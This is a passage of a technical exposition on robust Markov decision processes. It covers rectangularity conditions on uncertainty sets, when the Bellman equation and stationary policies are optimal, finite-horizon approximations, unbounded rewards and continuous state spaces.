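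If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can send the agent around it and reach the lower bound. With $n=4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this return is 2.91, while a loop through three vertices gives 3.69.

Conversely, suppose some kernel reaches the bound. Then $\tau$ must equal $n$ with certainty. By a theorem of Birkhoff, every kernel that satisfies the extra condition is an average of deterministic kernels, each with exactly one arrow into and one arrow out of every vertex. If the agent returned to $s_0$ in fewer than $n$ steps under one of these, it would do so with positive probability under the average. So under each of them the agent visits all $n$ vertices before it returns, which makes each one a Hamiltonian cycle.

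A fast method for computing the worst-case return for any convex uncertainty set would therefore also give a fast way to solve the puzzle and every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Without the extra condition, the set would be s-rectangular and the adversary's problem would be easy.

### Why the Bellman equation needs a product

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves when a closed set $\mathcal{P}$ is compatible with the Bellman equation. The max-min value over the convex hull of $\mathcal{P}$ equals $p_0\cdot v^*$ for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if this hull is s-rectangular.

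If the Bellman value is always right for $\mathcal{P}$ itself, the hull must also be s-rectangular. Extending $\mathcal{P}$ to its hull cannot raise the max-min value, and it leaves $T$ and the guarantee $p_0\cdot v^*$ unchanged, so a Bellman value that is right for $\mathcal{P}$ is also right for the hull. The converse fails in the linked example where $p$ can only be 0 or 1, because the hull is s-rectangular but memory raises the guarantee above the Bellman value.

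The proof goes through a property that Grand-Clément and his co-authors call simultaneous solvability. Take any table of numbers $U(s,a,s')$ and consider, for each state $s$, the problem

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,U(s,a,s').$$

The property holds if, for every table $U$, a single kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ solves these problems for all states at once.

Suppose first that the Bellman value is always right. Set $\gamma=0$, let the agent start in each state with equal probability, and use $U$ minus an offset for each action as the rewards. In every state, the worst-case reward is a concave function of the agent's mixture, so it has a tangent at the equal mixture. If the offsets are the slopes of this tangent, mixing all actions equally is optimal in every state. The Bellman value is then the average, over the states, of the separate minima for the equal mixture. Since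 no policy can guarantee more than the Bellman value, some kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ must reduce this policy's return to that average. No kernel can go below the separate minimum in any state, so this one must attain the minimum in every state. The offsets do not depend on the kernel, so the same kernel also solves the original problems with $U$.

Now suppose that simultaneous solvability holds but the hull is not s-rectangular. Then the s-rectangular extension of the hull contains a kernel $P'$ outside the hull. A hyperplane separates $P'$ from the hull, so for some table $U$, the sum of the objectives over all states is lower at $P'$ than anywhere in the hull. But by simultaneous solvability, one kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ attains the separate minimum in every state, so no kernel in the extension can have a lower sum. This contradiction shows that the hull is s-rectangular. The remaining direction,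 from a convex s-rectangular set to a correct Bellman value, is the theorem about linked choices within each state.

Grand-Clément and colleagues proved the corresponding result for evaluating policies. The adversary's fixed-point equation gives the correct worst-case return for every stationary policy and all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if simultaneous solvability holds. Their example of a set that has this property but is not s-rectangular uses two states and one action. Each point $(p,q)$ in the set gives the probabilities of moving to the first state from the first and second states, respectively. The set consists of the four corners of the unit square and its centre. It is not a product set, because it contains $(1/2,1/2)$ and $(0,0)$ but not $(0,1/2)$. A linear function on the set always attains its minimum at a corner, so including the centre does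 not change the worst case.

By a companion theorem in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, if there are at least two states and two actions and $\mathcal{P}$ is closed and convex, then a uniformly optimal policy exists for all rewards and all discount factors if and only if $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular. The policy may use the whole history, so allowing memory does not widen the class of sets for which such a policy always exists. If the policy must also be deterministic, the condition is that the convex hull of $\mathcal{P}$ is sa-rectangular, and $\mathcal{P}$ itself need not be convex.

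The proof for convex sets again uses $\gamma=0$. If the set is not s-rectangular, there is a positive table $U$ for which some kernel $P'$ is worse in some state $\bar s$ than $P^*$, the worst kernel for a uniform start. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, one can choose rewards for which a uniformly optimal policy $\pi^*$ plays every action with positive probability and $r(s,a,s')=U(s,a,s')/\pi^*(s,a)$. If $\pi^*$ is optimal both for the uniform start and for a start in $\bar s$, then in $\bar s$ it must be a best response to both $P^*$ and $P'$. A best response that plays every action with positive probability must get the same expected reward from each action. Under both kernels, the expected values of $U$ for the actions in $\bar s$ would then have to be proportional to the probabilities $\pi^*(\bar s,a)$. But one can choose $U$ so that the two lists of expected values are not proportional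 to each other, so no such policy exists.

### Factors that many states share

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied a linked model that nevertheless has a stationary deterministic optimal policy. Goh and colleagues had used the model before them to evaluate policies in health care. Every transition probability is a mixture of $r$ unknown distributions $w^1,\dots,w^r$ over the next state, called factors:

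$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i(s'),\qquad w^i\in\mathcal{W}^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, nonnegative and add up to 1. The transition is therefore equivalent to drawing a factor $i$ with probability $u_{sa}(i)$ and then drawing the next state from $w^i$. For example, one factor might describe tomorrow's traffic after rain and another the traffic after a dry night, and the probability of rain could depend on the state. Since all states share the same factors, changing one factor changes the transition probabilities in many states.

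The set is r-rectangular if the adversary picks each factor separately. Only this condition restricts the set, because Goyal and Grand-Clement show that one can write any uncertainty set in this form by giving each state-action pair its own factor and linking the factors. Every sa-rectangular set is r-rectangular. The simplest r-rectangular set that is not s-rectangular has two states, one action and a single factor, so the next state has the same unknown distribution from both states.

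Suppose that the reward $r(s,a)$ does not depend on the next state. For a given function $v$, the adversary then wants to minimize

$$\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\sum_{s'}w^i(s')\,v(s')$$

in every state and for every action. The weights are nonnegative, so it should choose each $w^i$ to make the average of $v$ under $w^i$ as small as possible. This choice is the same for all states and actions, and the aims never conflict. For the fixed point of the Bellman equation, these factors give a kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ that limits every policy, with or without memory, just as in the sa-rectangular case. Strong duality follows, a stationary deterministic policy is uniformly optimal, and the sets $\mathcal{W}^i$ need not be convex.

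This is consistent with the theorem that the Bellman equation needs a product, because that theorem requires the Bellman value to be right for all rewards, including those that depend on the next state. With such rewards, the adversary's objective for $w^i$ includes $r(s,a,s')$, so the best $w^i$ for one state can be poor for another.

When the kernel is known, it doesn't matter whether the reward depends on the next state, because $r(s,a,s')$ can be replaced by its average over $s'$. Here that average depends on the unknown probabilities, so this replacement doesn't work. Enlarging the state to record the last move, and giving the reward one step later, doesn't work either, because a factor shared by all states would become several factors over different sets of enlarged states, and the adversary could no longer choose them separately.

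An example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows what can go wrong with a single factor. It has two states, and the next state is $s_0$ with probability $p$ and $s_1$ otherwise, whatever the current state and action. The adversary picks $p$ from $[0,1]$. The agent starts in $s_0$ and bets at every step on whether it will stay in its state or move, with $\gamma=0.9$. A bet on staying has reward 0 if it is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. A bet on moving has reward 1 if it is right and $-1$ if it is wrong.

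A stationary policy that bets on staying with probability 2/3 in both states loses 1/3 per step on average for every $p$, which gives a return of $-3.33$. No stationary policy does better. If the agent bets on staying in $s_0$ with probability below 2/3, the adversary can keep it there with $p=1$, and the loss exceeds 1/3 per step. If that probability is at least 2/3, the adversary can choose $p=1/3$. The agent then loses 1/3 on average in $s_1$ whichever bet it makes, and at least 1/3 in $s_0$.

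An agent with memory can play this policy for two steps and then always bet that the next state will be $s_0$ if the first move led there, and $s_1$ otherwise. From then on it loses $p(1-p)$ per step on average, which is at most 1/4, and its guarantee rises to $-2.66$. More careful learning might improve on this, but no policy can guarantee more than $-1.33$, which is the best return if $p=2/3$ and the agent knows it.

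The Bellman value here is $-3.33$. It is computed as if the adversary used $p=2/3$ in $s_0$ and $p=1/3$ in $s_1$, which would make every bet lose 1/3 on average. The adversary can't do this when both states share one $p$. If $p=2/3$, for instance, a bet on moving in $s_1$ wins 1/3 on average.

Rewards that depend on the next state can also make r-rectangular sets hard to handle computationally. Suppose the adversary chooses one distribution over the vertices of a graph, and every next state is drawn from it. The agent earns 1 whenever two successive vertices are the same or are not joined by an edge. If the adversary spreads the probability equally over $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another, the agent earns 1 only when a vertex repeats, which happens with probability $1/k$. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the adversary's best choice is to do this with the largest such group.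 Computing the worst case would therefore give the size of the largest group, which is NP-hard to find.

### The wider class of exceptions

For rewards that do not depend on the next state, Grand-Clément and colleagues found the exact condition under which the fixed-point equation evaluates every stationary policy correctly. For every policy $\pi$ and every function $v$ on the states, a single kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ must minimize

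$$\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

in all states at once. This is weaker than simultaneous solvability, because all states now share the same $v$ instead of having their own tables of numbers. The example of the three coin tosses fails even this weaker condition. One can attach its payments to the states where the agent earns them, so restricting the rewards is not enough by itself to make memory useless.

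If the condition holds, robust value iteration finds a best stationary policy, whether or not $\mathcal{P}$ is convex. In this sense the difficulty of the robust problem lies in evaluating policies, since the agent's choices always have a product structure. To show that memory does not help, Grand-Clément and colleagues also assume that $\mathcal{P}$ is convex. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because non-convex s-rectangular sets satisfy the condition, yet policies with memory can still outperform stationary ones on them. Convexity is not needed if, for each $v$, a single kernel is worst for all state-action pairs at once, as with r-rectangular sets. In that case, a deterministic policy is optimal.

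The condition also covers sets in which the weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are uncertain, provided that the adversary chooses them separately for every state. This class includes all s-rectangular and all r-rectangular sets with closed components. It also includes models in which the transitions from some states are s-rectangular and those from the others depend on common factors. Because the unknown weights multiply the unknown factors, such sets need not be convex, even if the weights and the factors each come from convex sets. But the duality proof does not need all of $\mathcal{P}$ to be convex. For a given $v$, the same factors are worst in every state. Once they are fixed, the value of a step is linear in the weights, so one can swap max and min in each state if its set of possible weights is convex. The resulting weights and factors form a kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ that limits what any policy can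 achieve, and a stationary policy is again optimal.

For every set $\mathcal{P}$ that satisfies the condition, a stationary policy has the same worst-case return over $\mathcal{P}$ as over its s-rectangular extension. If $\mathcal{P}$ is r-rectangular, the worst-case return is also the same over the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. The links between states therefore rule out some kernels without raising the worst-case return. This weakens the main argument for such models, which researchers introduced because they found rectangular sets too pessimistic.

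Goyal and Grand-Clement reported experiments in which their robust policy had a better worst case and a better return under the estimated kernel than a policy based on an s-rectangular set. The links between states cannot account for this gain, so it must come from the size and shape of the sets they compared. Factors may still be a sensible way to build an uncertainty set from data. But a set whose links protect the agent must violate the condition, and Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest looking for such sets for which other methods can solve the problem efficiently.

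### Limits on the number of deviations

Another way to restrain the adversary is to limit how often it may depart from an estimated kernel $\hat P$. In the model known as "lightning does not strike twice", the adversary sees each action before it responds, and it may deviate at most $K$ times along a trajectory. Let $V_j(s)$ be the value in state $s$ when $j$ deviations remain. For $j\ge1$ it satisfies

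$$V_j(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{\hat P(s,a)\cdot\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V_j\big),\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}p\cdot\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V_{j-1}\big)\Big\},$$

where the dots stand for averages over the next state. If no deviations remain, only $\hat P$ is possible. The best action can depend on $j$, so a policy that looks only at $s$ may be too weak. But it is enough to remember one number, and a policy that depends on the pair $(s,j)$ is optimal. The set need not be convex, because the adversary already knows the action.

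Suppose a contractor has two jobs and the adversary has one deviation. A bold approach earns 1 on the first job and 3 on the second, or nothing if the adversary uses its deviation to make it fail. A cautious approach earns 0 on the first job and 1 on the second. There is no discounting. The contractor should be bold on the first job. If that job fails, the deviation is gone and being bold on the second job earns 3. If it succeeds, the contractor should be cautious and earn 1 more, for a total of 2. The guarantee is therefore 2. A contractor who ignored how the first job went could guarantee at most 5/3, by being bold on the second job with probability 1/3.

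Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized this idea to k-rectangular sets, for finite-horizon problems in which the agent visits each state at most once. After the adversary has chosen in some states, a set of choices remains open to it in the others. The uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most $k$ different sets can arise in this way. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because earlier choices never restrict later ones. A limit of $K$ deviations gives at most $K+1$ sets, one for each number of deviations left. To act optimally, the agent has to remember which of the $k$ sets applies, and adding this information to the state makes dynamic programming work again.

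The agent must also be able to find out which set applies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out that the agent in these models observes the probabilities the adversary chose, whereas an agent in an ordinary robust problem sees only the next state. The contractor can tell from a failed job that the adversary has used its deviation, because the bold approach never fails otherwise. If bold jobs sometimes failed under $\hat P$ as well, the contractor could not tell how many deviations remained, even from a complete record of states and actions.

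## Bounded rewards and the passage to an infinite horizon

The contractor had only two jobs, so we could work out the best approach to the second and then to the first. A problem that never ends has no last step to work backwards from. But if rewards are bounded and the agent discounts them, a long finite problem has nearly the same value as the infinite one, and results about finite horizons also apply to the infinite problem.

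### Planning backwards from the last step

Suppose a problem with an s-rectangular set ends after $H$ steps and the adversary can choose again at every step. Let $v_k(s)$ be the largest return the agent can guarantee from $s$ when $k$ steps remain, with $v_0=0$. Backward induction computes $v_k=Tv_{k-1}$, and any mixture of actions that attains the maximum in $(Tv_{k-1})(s)$ is optimal in $s$ with $k$ steps left. The resulting policy is Markov but usually changes with time, because an action that brings reward only later is worthless if the problem ends first.

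For example, a freelancer can earn 1 in a month of routine work or spend the month, unpaid, applying for a permanent post that pays 2 a month. An application succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The post is always worth at least as much as freelancing, so the worst case is a success probability of 0.5. If $g_k$ is the value of holding the post with $k$ months left and $v_k$ is the value of freelancing, applying is better when $0.45\,(g_{k-1}-v_{k-1})>1$. The left side is 0 with one month left, 0.45 with two, 0.86 with three and 1.22 with four, and it keeps rising after that. So the freelancer should apply every month until an application succeeds or only three months remain. A longer horizon adds months at the beginning, and in those months a freelancer without the post should still apply.

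This pattern is general. In a discounted problem with a known kernel, every action that is optimal with enough steps left is also optimal for the infinite horizon. This is the turnpike theorem, and Piunovskiy (2021) gives a short proof in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*. The name comes from the shape of the best path, which on a map looks like a motorway with an entrance ramp and an exit ramp (*The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, 2012).

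The proof also works for sa-rectangular sets. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of $v^*(s)$ in the Bellman equation. If $v_k$ is within $\Delta/2$ of $v^*$ in every state, replacing $v^*$ by $v_k$ changes the worst-case value of each action by less than $\Delta/2$, so every suboptimal action is still worse than the best one. For the freelancer, $\Delta$ is about 0.64, and the proof guarantees the right choice when at least about 40 months remain, although four are enough.

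The theorem has a gap when several actions are optimal for the infinite horizon. Piunovskiy notes that the best first action in the finite problem can then depend on the length of the horizon, no matter how long it is.

When the agent must randomize, the optimal finite-horizon policy may keep changing however many steps are left. In the earlier example, the only optimal stationary policy plays $a_1$ with probability $\sqrt3-1\approx0.7321$. With two steps left the optimal probability is $3/4$, with three it is $25/34\approx0.7353$, and with four it is about $0.7327$. These probabilities are all rational, because they are computed from rational data by addition, multiplication and division. They converge to $\sqrt3-1$ but never reach it, because it is irrational.

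Backward induction also lets the adversary change kernels between periods, which a static adversary cannot do. Suppose an employee has no choices to make, and the adversary's set contains two kernels. One keeps the employee in a job that pays 1 a month. The other starts a month of unpaid training, followed by a job that pays 3 a month. In the last month, training is worse for the employee because it pays nothing, but in the month before, staying in the current job is worse. With two months left and $\gamma=0.9$, backward induction therefore gives a value of 1. A static adversary must use the same kernel in both months, so its best choice is to keep the employee in the current job, which gives a value of 1.9.

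One remedy, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* adopts, is to give every period its own copy of each state. A static adversary can then choose separately for each period, and a stationary policy on the copies is a Markov policy in the original problem. But the difference between the two adversaries hardly matters on a long horizon. With 30 months left, the two values differ by only $0.9^{29}\approx0.05$, and in the infinite-horizon problem both adversaries withhold the training forever.

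### The tail bound

Let $R_H(\pi,P)$ be the return from the first $H$ steps alone. If $r_{\max}$ again bounds the size of every reward, step $t$ contributes at most $\gamma^t r_{\max}$ to the return, so

$$|R(\pi,P)-R_H(\pi,P)|\ \le\ \sum_{t=H}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{\max}\ =\ \frac{\gamma^H r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\ =:\ \varepsilon_H.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy or the kernel, so the same horizon is long enough for every policy and every kernel, even for policies with unlimited memory and adversaries that change the kernel at every step.

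Because of this uniformity, the limit can pass through the supremum and the infimum. For every $\pi$ and $P$,

$$R_H(\pi,P)-\varepsilon_H\ \le\ R(\pi,P)\ \le\ R_H(\pi,P)+\varepsilon_H.$$

Taking the infimum over kernels preserves both inequalities, and so does taking the supremum over policies afterwards. The max-min values of the finite and the infinite problem therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon_H$, and since $\varepsilon_H$ goes to zero,

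$$\lim_{H\to\infty}\ \sup_{\pi}\inf_{P}R_H(\pi,P)\ =\ \sup_{\pi}\inf_{P}\ \lim_{H\to\infty}R_H(\pi,P).$$

The same argument applies to the min-max value and to agents restricted to stationary or Markov policies. Therefore, if strong duality holds for every finite horizon, it also holds for the infinite horizon.

For $r_{\max}=1$, the error bound first falls below 0.01 at a horizon of 66 steps when $\gamma=0.9$ and 917 steps when $\gamma=0.99$.

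The bound also shows that an agent loses little by using a stationary policy in a long finite problem with an s-rectangular set. The stationary policy $\pi^*$ that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation guarantees at least $p_0\cdot v^*-\varepsilon_H$ over $H$ steps. If the adversary can choose afresh at every step based on the history, no policy can guarantee more than $p_0\cdot v^*+\varepsilon_H$, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon_H$, even if the optimal finite-horizon policy changes a lot near the end.

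For uncertainty sets where memory helps, the tail bound limits how long an agent needs it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that for every $\varepsilon>0$ some $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is eventually stationary. The agent follows an optimal history-dependent policy for $H$ steps and then uses any stationary rule. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, 66 steps of memory are enough to come within 0.01 of the optimum. This helps little in practice, because even a problem with two states and two actions has about $2.7\times10^{39}$ possible histories by the 66th step.

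### Why best policies and worst kernels exist

Every policy has a worst kernel in a compact uncertainty set because the return is continuous in the kernel. The tail bound shows that it is continuous in the policy and the kernel together. Say that policies $\pi_n$ converge to $\pi$ if their action probabilities converge after every history. If the kernels $P_n$ also converge to $P$, then

$$|R(\pi_n,P_n)-R(\pi,P)|\ \le\ 2\varepsilon_H+|R_H(\pi_n,P_n)-R_H(\pi,P)|.$$

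We first choose $H$ to make $\varepsilon_H$ small, and then choose $n$ to make the last term small. Such an $n$ exists because $R_H$ is a polynomial in finitely many probabilities.

This continuity gives a direct proof that an optimal policy exists for every uncertainty set. Some sequence of policies has guarantees that approach the max-min value. There are countably many finite histories, so one can list them and choose a subsequence whose action probabilities converge after the first history, then a subsequence of that one whose action probabilities converge after the second, and so on. The diagonal sequence, whose nth policy is the nth policy of the nth subsequence, converges after every history. By continuity, the limit policy's return under each kernel is the limit of the returns along the diagonal sequence, so the limit policy guarantees at least the max-min value.

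Continuity also has a useful numerical form. Suppose that for every state and action, two kernels differ by at most $\delta$ when one adds up the absolute differences between their probabilities. Replace one kernel by the other one step at a time. The replacement at step $t$ changes the return by at most $\gamma^t\delta\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, because everything from that step on is worth at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value when valued at that step. Adding up these changes gives

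$$|R(\pi,P)-R(\pi,P')|\ \le\ \frac{\delta\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for every policy. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $r_{\max}=1$ the right side is $100\,\delta$. An analyst can therefore replace an infinite uncertainty set by a finite selection of its kernels, and if every kernel in the set is within 0.0001 of a selected one, the max-min value rises by at most 0.01.

### When bounded rewards are not enough

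All of this relies on both discounting and bounded rewards. Suppose there is no discounting. A process leaves its initial state with probability $p$ at each step and collects a single reward of 1 when it leaves. The adversary picks $p$ from $(0,1]$. The expected return over $H$ steps is $1-(1-p)^H$.

| | $H=10$ | $H=100$ | $H=1000$ | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.1$ | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
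| $p=0.01$ | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 |
| $p=0.001$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Infimum over $p$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For every $p$ the process eventually leaves, so the infinite-horizon return is 1 whatever the adversary does. But for any finite horizon the adversary can choose $p$ so small that the process will almost certainly still be waiting at the end. Because no single horizon is long enough for every $p$, the worst-case finite-horizon return tends to 0 as the horizon grows, even though the worst-case infinite-horizon return is 1.

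A lower bound on $p$ makes the interchange valid. For example, if $p\ge0.05$, the process leaves within 90 steps with probability above 0.99 under every kernel. Discounting also makes the interchange valid, because the return is then $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, which goes to 0 with $p$. The infinite-horizon worst case is therefore 0, the same as the finite-horizon ones, although no $p$ in the set attains this infimum.

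The Constant-Support Assumption in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) supplies such a lower bound. It requires, roughly, that the possible successors of each action are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. If leaving is always possible and the set of allowed $p$ is closed, that set has a positive minimum.

They also warn that undiscounted value iteration often stops when its result is still arbitrarily far from the true value. In the leaving example with $p=0.001$, the first update raises the estimate from 0 to 0.001, and later updates add even less. A program that stops when the change is no more than 0.001 would therefore report 0.001 instead of 1. The size of the last change limits the remaining error only with discounting. For closed sets that satisfy the Constant-Support Assumption, Meggendorfer and colleagues developed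 algorithms that give a guaranteed error bound at any time during the computation.

Adding the missing endpoint $p=0$ would also repair the leaving example, since a process that never leaves earns 0. But a closed set is not enough in general. Suppose the process passes through two states in turn and leaves each with the same probability $p$ per step, where $p$ can be any number from 0 to 1. It earns $-1$ on leaving the first state and $+1$ on leaving the second. Without discounting, the total over an infinite horizon is 0 for every $p$. Over $H$ steps, the total is $-1$ if the process has left only the first state and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is $-Hp(1-p)^{H-1}$. The adversary does most harm with $p=1/H$, which maximizes the probability that the horizon falls between the two rewards. The worst case is $-0.39$ for $H=10$ and tends to $-1/e\approx-0.37$ as $H$ grows, not to the infinite-horizon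 value of 0.

The agent may also have no optimal policy. Suppose an adversary secretly picks one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.6. The agent may watch as many tosses as it likes before betting once on which coin it is, and it earns 1 if it is right. Without discounting, waiting doesn't reduce the reward, and more tosses allow a better guess, so the agent can guarantee an expected return as close to 1 as it likes. No policy guarantees exactly 1, because any finite run of tosses could have come from either coin.

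The existence proof fails here because, as $n$ grows, the policies that bet after $n$ tosses converge to the policy that watches forever and earns 0. With discounting, later rewards are worth less, and an optimal policy exists. For $\gamma=0.99$, among the rules that watch a fixed number of tosses and follow the majority, the best one watches 15 and guarantees 0.68.

### Rewards without a bound

Rewards are always bounded in a model with finitely many states and actions, but they may be unbounded if there are infinitely many states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of an economy whose state is its capital stock and whose reward is the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

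The usual remedy is to let the bound depend on the state. One looks for a function $w\ge1$ on the states and constants $c$ and $\kappa$, with $\gamma\kappa<1$, such that for all states and actions and every kernel in the uncertainty set,

$$|r(s,a)|\le c\,w(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(s')\mid s,a\big]\le\kappa\,w(s).$$

The second inequality is a growth condition, which limits how fast the bound can rise along a trajectory. The expected reward at step $t$ is then at most $c\,\kappa^t w(s_0)$ in absolute value, and the tail bound becomes

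$$|R(\pi,P)-R_H(\pi,P)|\ \le\ \frac{c\,w(s_0)\,(\gamma\kappa)^H}{1-\gamma\kappa}.$$

The error bound still holds for all policies and kernels at once, so the limit can be exchanged with the supremum and infimum, but states with a large $w$ need a longer horizon. If rewards can grow by 5% per step and $\gamma=0.9$, then $\gamma\kappa=0.945$. With $c=w(s_0)=1$, getting the error below 0.01 takes 133 steps, about twice as many as with bounded rewards.

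The operator $T$ also remains a contraction if one measures the distance between two functions $u$ and $v$ relative to $w$, as $\sup_s|u(s)-v(s)|/w(s)$. For the economy with logarithmic rewards, the survey uses $w(k)=1+|\log k|$, where $k$ is the capital stock.

The same $\kappa$ must work for every kernel. Suppose a debt starts at 1, the agent pays its current size at every step, and the debt then grows by a factor $g$ that the adversary picks from $[1, 1/\gamma)$. The return is $-1/(1-\gamma g)$, which is finite for every allowed $g$, but the worst case over $g$ is $-\infty$. For $\gamma=0.9$, the return is $-100$ when $g=1.1$ and $-1000$ when $g=1.11$. Each kernel satisfies the growth condition with its own $\kappa$, but no single $\kappa$ with $\gamma\kappa<1$ works for all of them.

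Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, impose such conditions on a finite-horizon problem whose costs may be unbounded. They bound positive and negative costs separately, and the bounds must hold for every distribution that nature may choose. Costs can grow faster than in an infinite-horizon problem, because a sum of finitely many finite expectations is finite. In their model, nature sees the action, and under suitable continuity and compactness conditions the controller and nature both have deterministic optimal policies.

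### Infinitely many states

The derivation of the tail bound does not depend on the number of states, so the bound and the interchange of limits hold for any state space with bounded rewards. The existence proofs do use finiteness. With infinitely many states, the return over $H$ steps is no longer a polynomial in finitely many probabilities, and a closed set of kernels need not be compact. For instance, suppose the adversary can choose any distribution over the states $1,2,3,\dots$ for the agent's next state, and state $n$ gives a reward of $1/n$ once. The set of these distributions is closed, but none attains the worst-case return of 0, because the adversary can always lower the return by sending the agent to a state with a higher number.

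Infinite action sets cause a similar problem for the agent. An agent that can name any number below 1, and receives that number as its reward, has no best action. Theorems about infinite spaces therefore usually assume that the sets of choices are compact and that rewards and transitions vary continuously.

When the states form a continuum, such as all possible positions of a drone, a rule that picks a best action in each state might be so irregular that the expected return is not defined. To prevent this, the policy must be measurable, which roughly means that one can assign a probability to the set of states in which it takes a given action. Measurable selection theorems give conditions under which a measurable policy can pick a best action in every state. The adversary's choices must also be measurable.

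*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite set of actions and $K$ kernels $P_1,\dots,P_K$, which may be unknown as long as one can sample from them. In each state the adversary picks weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ from a closed set $W$, and the next state follows the weighted mixture of the kernels. In an inventory problem, for example, the kernels might describe low, normal and peak demand. The uncertainty set is s-rectangular, and although there are infinitely many states, the adversary chooses only $K$ numbers in each.

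If the agent mixes its actions with probabilities $x(a)$, the value of a step is

$$\sum_a x(a)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big).$$

The kernels are weakly continuous, meaning that the expectation of any bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously with the current state. So if $v$ is bounded and continuous, the value of a step is continuous in the state, the mixture and the weights. Since the mixtures and weights come from compact sets, Berge's theorem implies that minimizing over the weights and then maximizing over the mixtures gives a continuous function of the state. Therefore $T$ maps bounded continuous functions to bounded continuous functions, and its fixed point $v^*$ is also bounded and continuous. A measurable selection of the best mixtures then gives a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state.

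Other models need similar conditions. *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* (2022) assumes that the adversary's set of distributions varies continuously with the state and action. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) assumes continuous dynamics and compact action sets that vary continuously with the state, and shows that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

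Memory has the same effect here as in finite problems. *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which the next state is a known function of the state, the action and random noise, and the adversary chooses the distribution of the noise. Rewards are bounded, and both the rewards and the dynamics are uniformly continuous. If the adversary sees the current action, the Bellman value is correct for all nine pairings of agent and adversary memory. Otherwise, it is correct for the six pairings in which the adversary remembers at least as much as the agent.

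The proof for an adversary that does not see the action begins with the tail bound. It truncates the problem after $T$ steps and uses the Bellman value of the state reached as the final reward. At each of these steps, the adversary measurably selects a distribution that is nearly the worst for the agent's policy. Because there are finitely many steps, the small errors add up to a small total. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a truncation error of 0.01, the paper's formula gives $T=77$.

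According to Wang and colleagues, González-Trejo and co-authors had already proved in 2002 the version in which both sides remember everything and the adversary sees the action. That work on minimax control also uses weaker assumptions, with growth conditions in place of bounded rewards and semicontinuity in place of uniform continuity. Semicontinuity allows a function to jump, but only in one direction. For example, a reward that jumps upwards at a single point still has a maximum on a compact set of actions, but it may not have one if it jumps downwards there.

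Without any continuity, even the value of the game may be hard to define. The states from which an adversary can push the return below a given level need not form a Borel set, the kind normally used in probability theory, and each further alternation of maximum and minimum can produce more complicated sets. In *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, Yu (2022) allows a wider class of policies, the universally measurable ones, and proves that nearly optimal policies exist for various criteria when a single agent controls the system. To extend the results to a class of minimax problems, Yu assumes the axiom of analytic determinacy, which does not follow from the standard axioms of set theory.

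Continuous state spaces also make the optimal policy harder to compute, since no computer can store a separate value for every state. A common approach restricts $v$ to combinations of a few chosen functions and, after each update, replaces the result with the closest such combination. The update shrinks the largest error, but the replacement minimizes the average squared error, so the two steps together may shrink neither error, and the iteration can diverge. Li and colleagues note that earlier methods avoided divergence only by requiring a small discount factor or a very small uncertainty set. For mixtures of $K$ kernels, their method needs neither condition. The number of samples it needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate, even for an ordinary decision process with a single unknown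 kernel.

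## Entropy bonuses for the agent and entropy limits on the adversary

Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps trying different actions while it learns. The bonus is also useful in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, because a model that gives every action some probability can fit any behaviour. But the bonus depends on the policy, so results about fixed, bounded rewards do not automatically cover it.

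### The bonus and its bounds

The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy. If an agent picks action $a$ with probability $x(a)$, the entropy of its choice is

$$\mathcal{H}(x)=-\sum_a x(a)\log x(a),$$

with natural logarithms and $0\log 0=0$. Entropy is 0 if one action is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin, and $\log|A|$, its maximum, if all actions are equally likely. The agent now maximizes

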